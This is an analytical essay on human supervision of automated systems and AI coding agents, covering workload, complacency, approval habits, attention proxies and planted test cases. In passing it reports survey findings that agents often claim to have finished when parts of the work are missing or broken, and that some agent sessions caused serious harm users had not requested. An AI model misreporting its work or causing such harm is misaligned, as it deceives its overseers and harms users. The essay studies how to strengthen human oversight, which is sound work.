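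In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half of the time. However, four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and the second best did well by periodically switching attention back to the task. Distraction during a quiet task does not always harm performance, provided that the person returns to the task often enough and the system signals when it needs help. The experiment provides less evidence about faults that the system does not announce.

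Textbooks often represent the dangers of too much and too little work with an inverted U-shaped curve, on which performance is best at a moderate level and falls on both sides. The idea comes from research on arousal. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes by giving them electric shocks for wrong choices. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. Later studies, summarised by Longo and colleagues, found that people did better on complex tasks at lower arousal and on simple tasks at higher arousal.

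Yerkes and Dodson's experiment is weak support for a curve relating a supervisor's workload to missed faults. They varied the strength of a punishment and measured how quickly mice learned, and when the discrimination was easy, the mice kept learning faster as the shocks got stronger. Arousal also differs from workload, since a drowsy person can have a heavy workload and an agitated person can have nothing to do.

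The curve is also hard to test. Longo and colleagues report that the best level of arousal depends on the difficulty of the task and on the person's skill, personality and familiarity with the task. Because the peak can move for so many reasons, almost any result can be explained afterwards. If performance fell as the work increased, a researcher can say the person was past the peak, and if it rose, that they had not reached it yet. A study can test the curve only if it predicts where the peak will be before measuring performance.

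Hart notes that a vigilance task that seems undemanding can carry an extremely high workload because it is so boring. A supervisor with few events to handle may therefore report as much load as one with far too many. Both extremes can harm supervision, but the research does not establish a single right amount of work between them.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

Organisations nevertheless have to decide how many systems to give each supervisor. Suppose that an agent can work alone for nine minutes before it needs attention. This is its neglect time, NT. The supervisor then spends three minutes on it, which is the interaction time, IT. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to NT/IT = 3 others. Counting the first agent as well gives what roboticists call the fan-out, the largest number of systems that one person can handle:

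fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 9/3 + 1 = 4

One supervisor can handle four agents only if they need attention one after another, without overlap. Each agent then gets three minutes out of every twelve, and the supervisor has no free time.

In practice, requests bunch together and agents have to wait. The length of the wait can be calculated with a finite-source queue, a model in which a fixed number of systems share one attendant. Here both times keep their averages of nine and three minutes but follow exponential distributions, so many are short, a few are very long, and knowing how long one has lasted doesn't help predict how much time remains.

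In this calculation, n is the number of agents that are waiting for attention or receiving it. The other 4 − n agents are working, and each asks for attention every nine minutes on average, so the number rises at a rate of (4 − n)/9 per minute. While any agent needs attention, the supervisor finishes one request every three minutes, so the number falls at a rate of 1/3 per minute. Over a long period, the number must go from n to n + 1 as often as it goes back, so the time spent at n + 1 is (4 − n)/3 times the time spent at n.

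For every minute in which no agent needs attention, there are 4/3 minutes in which one does, 4/3 in which two do, 8/9 in which three do and 8/27 in which all four do. Including the first minute, these add up to 4.85 minutes. The supervisor is therefore free for 1 ÷ 4.85, or 21%, of the time and busy for 79%.

A supervisor who is busy 79% of the time finishes a three-minute request every 3.78 minutes on average, so each of the four agents gets attention once every 15.1 minutes. It works for nine of those minutes and takes up the supervisor's time for three, which leaves 3.1 minutes of waiting. The same calculation for other numbers of agents gives these results:

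| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait per request | Agents working at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | none | 0.75 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 1.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.8 minutes | 1.96 |
| 4 | 79% | 3.1 minutes | 2.38 |
| 5 | 89% | 4.9 minutes | 2.67 |
| 6 | 95% | 7.0 minutes | 2.84 |

Each extra agent adds less to the total work done and more to the time requests spend waiting for the supervisor. Going from five agents to six adds only about a sixth of the work of one continuously working agent, and every request waits two minutes longer. If the delay matters, because an agent is holding up a customer or a vehicle is running out of fuel, the practical limit on the number of agents is well below the number that would fill all of the supervisor's time.

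People may also start to perform worse before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight while handling secondary tasks. Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

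With a limit of 70%, the supervisor in the example should have three agents rather than four. But the 70% figure comes from one kind of simulation, so an organisation should test it on its own work before relying on it. Busy time is also hard to define for a supervisor. If it includes only visible actions such as clicks and commands, someone who is reading carefully counts as idle.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats interaction time as fixed. A supervisor who cuts each check from three minutes to one raises the fan-out from four to ten, so careless supervision appears to increase capacity. The formula should therefore use the time a proper check takes, including the time needed to switch between agents, rather than the time supervisors actually spend.

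Neglect time is also hard to measure when an agent sends no requests to its supervisor. In that case, it has to mean how long the agent can safely run without a check, which activity logs don't record.

### Load among people who supervise AI agents

Developers who run several coding agents have arrived at similar numbers by trial and error. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most worked with two to four. One had delegated small, isolated jobs across 20 sessions, which fits the formula because such jobs should need little interaction. The developers typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, so they were filling the neglect time. The match with the three agents in the example is a coincidence, since nobody measured how long these agents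 could run alone or how long a proper check took.

Checking an agent's work properly might take a long time. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single user task. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take about 13 minutes. If the agent could work for nine minutes between checks, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, would be 1.7. Someone who supervises three or four such agents is almost certainly not reading everything.

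Long's team also built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need input. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed 63% more tickets per unit of time with it and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. Better displays can therefore help a person run more agents without making the agents' work any easier to judge.

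Surveys cover far more people but measure load less directly. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consultancy BCG, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose AI work required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity was higher with up to three AI tools but dropped sharply with four or more. The number of tools a person uses does not show how many run at once or how closely the person checks them, so the drop may not reflect a limit on fan-out, though it looks like one.

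The survey's best-known result is that 14% of the AI users had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), respondents said whether they had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". They therefore had to judge the cause of their own fatigue, and a single episode was enough for a yes. The question also combines using AI with overseeing it. ITPro reports the highest share, 26%, in marketing, compared with 18% in software development, so many of the yes answers may have little to do with supervising autonomous agents.

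Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that the people who said yes also reported more mistakes, both minor and serious. That is suggestive, but supervisors can't report faults they never learned they had missed. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People in overstretched teams might be tired anyway and also have more AI output to check. BCG also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on reorganising work around AI. Bedard herself called the findings an "early warning sign" in CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, which also reports that stress was lower among workers who used AI to take over repetitive tasks.

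Coding agents can reduce developers' workload and still be mentally demanding to supervise. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these users, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half (101) reported both.

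The two answers are compatible. If an agent turns six hours of writing code into two hours of checking it, total work falls even if each hour of checking is more intense than an hour of writing. The overlap is also close to the 52% (83% of 63%) that chance would produce, so whether a developer said that agents saved work gave little indication of how demanding that developer found the supervision.

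Respondents most often rated understanding and checking code they had not written as very or extremely demanding (59%). Nearly as many gave that rating to keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and to coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). About 41% of respondents often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

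Wu and colleagues also looked for a link between load and lower standards. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat stronger among those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a rank correlation of 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the ranked answers.

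The sample was not representative, and the questions had not been validated as psychological scales. The team discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents finished implausibly fast. The correlations also don't show which came first. Heavy supervision may lead developers to approve code they don't understand, a hypothesis Wu's team proposes for future testing, but approving such code may also make the next request harder to judge.

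## Disengagement, complacency and deliberate delegation

A developer may approve code without understanding it because they are exhausted or have too much to check. A rested developer with enough time may do the same because the agent has been right all week, because checking is dull, or because a mistake would be easy to undo. Rest or a shorter queue won't help in those cases.

Disengagement is withdrawing attention from the supervised task, as when a supervisor daydreams while an agent's log scrolls past. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. The two often occur together, but a supervisor can be complacent while working hard on something else, or disengaged despite knowing that the system is unreliable.

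Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's advice more weight than it deserves. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates it from complacency by the kind of error the system makes. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. For example, a supervisor shows automation bias by agreeing with an agent that a network problem caused a failed test when the log shows a bug. Complacency is exposed when a safety check fails to flag a dangerous deletion and the supervisor, who was counting on the check, never looked.

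The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty with taking over that Bainbridge described.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | The person's capacity has fallen | Rest |
| Overload | The work demands more than the person can supply | Fewer systems or requests |
| Disengagement | Attention has gone elsewhere | More to do, or a reason to care |
| Complacency | The person checks too seldom | Experience of the system failing, less competing work |
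| Automation bias | The person defers to the system's advice | Judging the case before seeing the advice |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The person has lost track of the work or the skill to do it | Regular spells of doing the work |

Some of these remedies work against each other. A second task may stop a bored supervisor from daydreaming, but it also competes with the checks.

### Complacency in the laboratory

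Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions and sometimes missed one.

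Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a smaller experiment of the same design, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine caught 14 of them on its high setting and nine on its low setting, leaving two or seven for the person. The setting stayed the same for half of the participants and switched every ten minutes for the rest. When the routine missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved away from the middle of its gauge. The researchers told participants to focus on the other two tasks, but also said that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

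The people whose automation kept changing soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those whose automation stayed the same caught far fewer. In the 1993 experiment, this difference appeared after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the smaller experiment, the automation stopped catching any malfunctions. The group with steady automation then caught more than before, but still fewer than the other group.

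Whether the steady automation had high or low reliability made no significant difference, though the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have been missed. This was surprising because people with the low setting had seven malfunctions to catch instead of two, which should have prompted them to look more often. Parasuraman's team explained the effect of steadiness with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that every similar encounter reinforces the view. By this explanation, automation that changed every ten minutes kept people from forming a fixed view.

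Detecting few failures does not prove that these people were complacent, because someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and the researchers had told them what to focus on. But the group with changing automation caught more malfunctions without doing significantly worse at the other tasks, so the others could probably have checked more without doing much worse at theirs.

People in the 1993 study detected malfunctions very efficiently when watching for them was their only task, however reliable the automation was. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise concluded from later research that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and neither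 training nor instructions prevent it. Reminding developers to read each request carefully is therefore unlikely to help much, especially if they are running two other agents while they wait.

### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task in which an expert system's role in people's decisions ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide.

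Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, or how well people perceive the relevant facts and understand what they mean together. Slower decisions went with poorer situation awareness, and people kept more of it when they had more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. This suggests leaving some decisions to the supervisor, because paying attention to a finished answer doesn't maintain situation awareness as well as producing the answer does.

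A short break from manual control may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the automation for ten, and then took it back. Their performance showed no lasting decline. But a supervisor has far more to catch up on after an agent has worked overnight on unfamiliar code.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this problem worse. They cite developers who become mentally distant from the code they have to review and who save effort by assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which careless oversight shapes later agents, if companies train those agents on people's responses.

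Their case for lasting damage is weaker. Some of the evidence comes from studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it shows that people miss more faults after a year of supervising agents. Their proposals, such as deliberate pauses at important decisions and rotating staff between duties, would be sensible even if the damage were temporary.

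### Warnings that people stop noticing

Psychologists use the term habituation for people's declining response to something that repeats without consequence. People can habituate even to accurate warnings, without deciding to ignore them. Wu and colleagues cite research in which repeated warnings received less attention over time. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. This may be habituation, but boredom or fatigue could produce the same decline.

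Learned disregard, by contrast, comes from false alarms. A person who finds that an alarm is usually wrong stops acting on it and may switch it off. *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems, and says designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the real problem is.

If an alarm catches 95% of faulty actions but also goes off for 5% of harmless ones, and one action in a thousand is faulty, then most alarms will be false. On average, 1,000 actions would produce 0.95 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 would be real. A supervisor who ignores the alarms because they are usually false is right about their reliability, but will miss the real fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real.

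A new color or layout may restore attention reduced by habituation, at least for a while. It won't do much for an alarm that is wrong 53 times out of 54, because people will soon learn that the new version is wrong just as often.

Approval prompts encourage both reactions because they are frequent and mostly concern harmless commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do push back on a different kind of request. But this comparison doesn't measure habituation, because a user may reject a safe plan simply to get a different design.

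### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. In-car video showed the operator looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

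The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, judged that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also blames Uber for overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to address their complacency.

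According to the NTSB, the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, so a long watch is a poor explanation for her inattention. Overload is too, since she had time to look at her phone. She was disengaged, but whether she was also complacent depends on what she believed about the car, which a camera can't record. She may have trusted it to stop for pedestrians, or she may have been bored and not thought about it.

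The right remedy would depend on the answer. Showing operators how often the system fails could correct misplaced trust but would do less about boredom. A second person in the car might have helped in either case by noticing the phone. Fortune reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one. The unit also had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. The camera recorded the operator's glances, but the recording could help prevent a crash only if someone reviewed it in time or the car reacted to it.

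Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. With this improvement, operators will see fewer failures and have less reason to watch the road.

### When checking less makes sense

Leaving a request unread can be a deliberate choice rather than a lapse. People delegate work to avoid doing all of it themselves, and an assistant saves them little time if they have to check its every action. If the system is reliable and its mistakes are easy to fix, checking less can be the right decision.

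Suppose that reading a command properly takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of faults, and that one command in a thousand is faulty. Each check then prevents 0.0008 faults on average, so checking saves time only if a missed fault would create more than 0.5 ÷ 0.0008 = 625 minutes of work, or about ten hours. At this failure rate, reading every command is a waste of time if the commands are edits that the developer can undo in a minute, but skipping the check is reckless if a command could erase a customer database.

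The supervisor rarely knows the failure rate, however. Someone who has seen 300 commands without a fault may feel safe, but even if one command in a hundred were faulty, there would be about a 5% chance of 300 good ones in a row. With one fault in a hundred, checking would save time overall if a missed fault wasted more than about an hour. Some of the 300 commands may also have had faults that the supervisor missed because they weren't looking.

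Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the agent actions sampled from customers' software appeared to be irreversible, which is somewhat reassuring. However, an AI model made these judgements, and it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. A small share of a very large number of actions is also still many irreversible actions, so a supervisor who wants to check less needs some way to identify them.

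An automatic check can also replace the supervisor's approval. Anthropic searched Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used its automatic check. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, but the result is still evidence against assuming that manual approval is safer.

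### What experienced users of coding agents do

If users became complacent with experience, they would hand over more and intervene less. The February 2026 data on Claude Code show only half of this pattern. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

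Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of attention, but it also offers other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input. The product asked for approval by default, and some newcomers may not have changed that setting yet.

The change of setting could account for the whole rise. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, whatever their experience. If shares of sessions are treated as shares of turns, the overall rate rises from 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%, although nobody has become more watchful. If the real gap between the two rates is less than 20 points, experienced users must also be interrupting more for some other reason. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would help to show how much of the rise comes from the change of setting.

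Interruptions are also only a rough measure of how often users catch faults. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns, and nobody has counted how many of those turns contained a fault.

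Experienced users interrupt more, so they probably haven't stopped paying attention altogether, but the data don't show that they check enough. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release.

In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer approves actions carefully. It also can't make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

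Some of this looks like sensible delegation. 21% of respondents often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files with little scrutiny, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. More developers gave agents a lot of freedom in testing (53%) than in security and compliance (39%).

But the type of work explained only about 2% of the variation in how much freedom developers gave the AI, while differences between developers explained 28%. If people were delegating mainly according to the stakes, the type of work should have mattered more. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from individual developers adjusting to particular jobs in ways the survey could not capture.

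Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve actions less carefully and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice were also more likely to approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The gap remained after Wu's team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

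These approvals are hard to describe as sound decisions about low stakes. But the answers are self-reports, and "without close review" can mean either approving a command without reading it or glancing at a familiar one. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may be more careful in general, or having something concrete to look at may help.

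Some users write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had done so by June 2026. Writing such a rule is better evidence of deliberate delegation than quickly clicking to approve a prompt. It does not prove that the choice was good, because many of the rules allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice means nearly any command.

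### Three approvals in two seconds

Ana, Ben and Chloe each take two seconds to approve a request to run the same short command. Their log entries are identical, but their reasons for approving so quickly differ. Ana has been on duty since dawn and barely took the request in. Ben is rested but no longer cares what the agent does. Chloe has run the command hundreds of times and recognised it at once.

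More entries would help if the commands vary. Chloe should slow down when she sees a command she doesn't know, while Ben has no reason to. Ana may or may not, depending on how tired she is, so her own earlier record is more useful. Fatigue is a likely explanation if she took longer over similar requests at the start of the shift and does so again after a night's sleep, which would change little for Ben.

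Giving them a reason to care is a less decisive test. If a manager tells them that the next hour's commands will affect real customers and Ben starts reading, he was evidently able to read all along. But Ana may improve too, as the tired students in the drone experiment did when the end was near. An eye tracker might show that Ben was looking elsewhere, but all three could have been looking at the command.

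The manager could also ask each of them, right after the click, what they had just approved. Ben probably couldn't say, but Chloe could. She might answer from general knowledge, so the manager should ask about a detail specific to that request, such as which folder the command would act on.

A command that deletes a folder of temporary files is harmless in one location and disastrous in another. Chloe may recognise the command at a glance and not check the location. If she doesn't check, spending two seconds on a request is sound delegation most of the time, but complacency when the folder is wrong. Only a request with the wrong folder in it would show whether she checks.

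## What a proxy must predict, and how planted test cases measure it

To find out whether Chloe checks folders, her manager could slip a planted test case, a request with the wrong folder, into her queue and see whether she refuses it. But this tests her at a single moment, and her manager also wants to know how alert she is for the rest of the shift. Only a proxy, such as response time or eye movement, can give a reading every few minutes. The readings are useful only if they help predict missed faults, and planted cases are the best way to find out whether they do.

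### Five conditions

For a reading to warn of missed faults by way of a mental state, five things have to be true.

1. The mental state affects misses. In Cummings's four-hour simulation, distraction alone was a poor guide to performance.
2. The observable follows that state more than it follows other causes. A fast heartbeat can come from hard thinking, but also from climbing the stairs.
3. The relation holds across people, tasks and days, or the organisation can calibrate it by first recording what is normal for each person and task. Ten seconds on a request may be slow for one supervisor and hasty for another.
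4. The relation survives the supervisor's knowing that someone records the observable. If managers treat quick approvals as careless, supervisors can wait five seconds before clicking and read no more than before.
5. The warning comes in time to act on it, which the camera recording from Uber's test car did not.

A reading can track attention fairly well and still predict misses poorly. Suppose the reading correlates at 0.5 with attention, and attention correlates at 0.5 with misses, both of which would be good results in psychology. If the reading is related to misses only through attention, it correlates with them at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and accounts for about 6% of their variation.

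In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) describe what they call the operational view, that a measure is justified if it predicts an outcome that matters, even if nobody can say what it represents. An organisation could then check whether quick approvals go with missed faults without identifying the supervisor's mental state. It would still have to calibrate the measure, allow for supervisors who adapt to it and get the warning in time. It would also have less guidance on how to respond, since a tired supervisor needs rest and a bored one may need more work. And it would need enough known misses to check the measure's predictions against, which ordinary work doesn't provide.

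### Why measures of the same person disagree

Self-report, behaviour and signals from the body often don't rise and fall together, which researchers call dissociation. This suggests that they don't all reflect a single underlying workload.

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while watching for threats, for changes on a display, or for both. The team recorded brain activity, blood flow, heartbeat and eye movements and asked for workload ratings. The individual measures were reliable, and several of them responded to differences between the tasks. But the team found no general workload factor underlying them, and warned against relying on several measures that may not agree, especially to judge an individual operator. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) compared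 chart readers' own workload ratings with estimates from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Here too, the measures agreed only to a limited and varying extent.

Workload ratings are also only loosely related to performance. Matthews and colleagues list ten performance scores from attention-demanding tasks, each with between 101 and 342 participants. People who rated their workload higher did significantly worse on only four of the ten. The strongest of these correlations, −0.35, accounts for 12% of the variation in performance. People's ratings of their own performance were a better guide, matching their actual performance on seven of the ten. Asking supervisors how well they did might therefore be more informative than asking how hard the work was, but they can't take into account faults they never noticed.

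*Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (Wickens and Yeh, 1988) offers one explanation. In its theory, performance depends on how much mental effort people invest, how efficiently they use it and how much their tasks compete for the same mental resources, while the feeling of workload grows with effort and with demands on working memory. Suppose a company offers supervisors a bonus for each fault they find. They try harder, catch more faults and report a heavier workload. A manager who read only the workload ratings would think that supervision had got worse.

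In a report for NASA, Yeh and Wickens also found that competition between two tasks affected performance more than it affected workload ratings, while having more simultaneous tasks or more items on the display raised the ratings. A supervisor reading two logs at once may therefore miss more than you would expect from their ratings.

Signals from the body can even move in the opposite direction from what researchers expect. Matthews and colleagues describe simulation studies in which harder tasks sometimes made the heartbeat less regular or weakened beta waves, a fast rhythm in the EEG. Researchers usually take a very regular heartbeat and strong beta waves as signs of high workload. Emotion and physical activity also affect the heart, and people differ in which signal responds most when they work harder. Matthews and colleagues doubt that better instruments would bring the measures into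 close agreement, because feeling busy, reacting physically and dividing one's attention are different things.

The measures may agree better within one person over time, which is a reason to compare supervisors with their own earlier records rather than with each other. Averaging several measures into one score could be misleading, since a supervisor who is strained but catching everything could get the same average as one who is relaxed because they have stopped looking.

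### When most warnings are wrong

Even a proxy that follows attention fairly well will raise many false alarms if lapses are rare. Suppose a system labels each minute of a shift as attentive or lapsed. It recognises 80% of the lapsed minutes and 80% of the attentive ones. (Engineers call these shares the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and this use of "sensitivity" has nothing to do with d'.) If lapses fill 5% of the time, an eight-hour shift looks like this on average:

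| | Alarm | No alarm | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor has lapsed | 19.2 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Supervisor is attentive | 91.2 | 364.8 | 456 |
| Total | 110.4 | 369.6 | 480 |

The alarm goes off about once every four minutes, and 19.2 of the 110.4 alarms (17%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to classify about 96% of attentive minutes correctly.

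Waiting for two alarms in a row would help if the errors were independent. The chance of two alarms would be 64% in a two-minute lapse, compared with 4% in two attentive minutes, and about 46% of double alarms would occur during real lapses. But errors are unlikely to be independent. If a supervisor's squint triggers a false drowsiness alarm from a camera in one minute, it will probably trigger another in the next.

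An alarm that is right 17% of the time is still informative, because the chance of a lapse is only 1.3% when there is no alarm. It might be good enough for deciding when to offer a break, which does little harm if the supervisor was fine, but it would be a very poor basis for a reprimand.

Detecting lapses may also prevent fewer misses than an organisation hopes. Suppose lapses take up 5% of a supervisor's time, and the supervisor misses every fault during a lapse and 20% of faults the rest of the time. Of 100 faults spread evenly over many shifts, the supervisor would miss the five that arrive during lapses and 19 of the other 95, or 24 in total. If a detector ended 80% of the lapses before the fault arrived, the supervisor would catch about three more faults and still miss 21.

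### Why the approval rate fails

The share of requests that a supervisor approves is easy to calculate but does not by itself measure attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts it at roughly 93% for Claude Code, and the company reported 97% in August 2026. Approving 97% of requests is correct if 97% of them are safe.

A supervisor who catches no dangerous requests can have the same approval rate as one who catches them all. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One supervisor refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests, while another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

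The approval rate can also change because the agent asks about different things, even if the supervisor behaves the same way. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox, a walled-off environment in which the agent can work without asking, cut permission prompts by 84%. For example, a user who gets 1,000 prompts and refuses only the 30 that deserve refusal would have an approval rate of 97%. If the sandbox removed 840 harmless prompts, the same user would approve 130 of the remaining 160, or 81%.

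An approval rate becomes informative when somebody knows how many of the requests are dangerous. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and 7% of players approved every command. With so many threats, those players can't have been choosing carefully. An organisation can get the same knowledge in real work by planting some dangerous requests itself.

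### Planted threats at the airport

Airports have the most experience with planted test cases. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in hand luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get one. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the officer checks the image again with the planted item removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

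Airports use the system partly to measure officers' performance and partly to improve it. People tend to miss rare targets, and the planted threats keep officers expecting to find something. The system also gives officers feedback, which the job otherwise lacks. In the European Union, officers whose hit rate on planted images falls below a threshold must have extra training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. They first examined reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. To estimate it, they repeatedly divided each officer's results at random into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed. A standard formula then accurately predicted how reliability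 grew with the number of images. If it is r for some number of images, then for k times as many it is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On average, an officer had to see 125 planted images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7. With 1.71 times as many, or 214, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.71 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 0.71 × 0.7) = 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 required 481 images.

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At the airport, 0.8 became harder to reach over time because officers' hit rates climbed towards 90%, which left less room for differences between them. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 required 324 images, more than about 82% of the officers had seen. The officers' hit rates may have risen because they got better at the job or because they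 had learned to recognise the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser's team compared it with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of these items. Officers whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test, which corresponds to a rise from 79% to about 85%.

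This is some of the best evidence that planted cases measure what they should, but the effect is modest. The difficulty of the covert test mattered more. The odds of finding the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. The team also averaged each officer's planted-image results from the half-year on either side of the covert test, so the study shows that the two scores are associated but doesn't test whether planted-image scores predict later misses. An earlier study of different data found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

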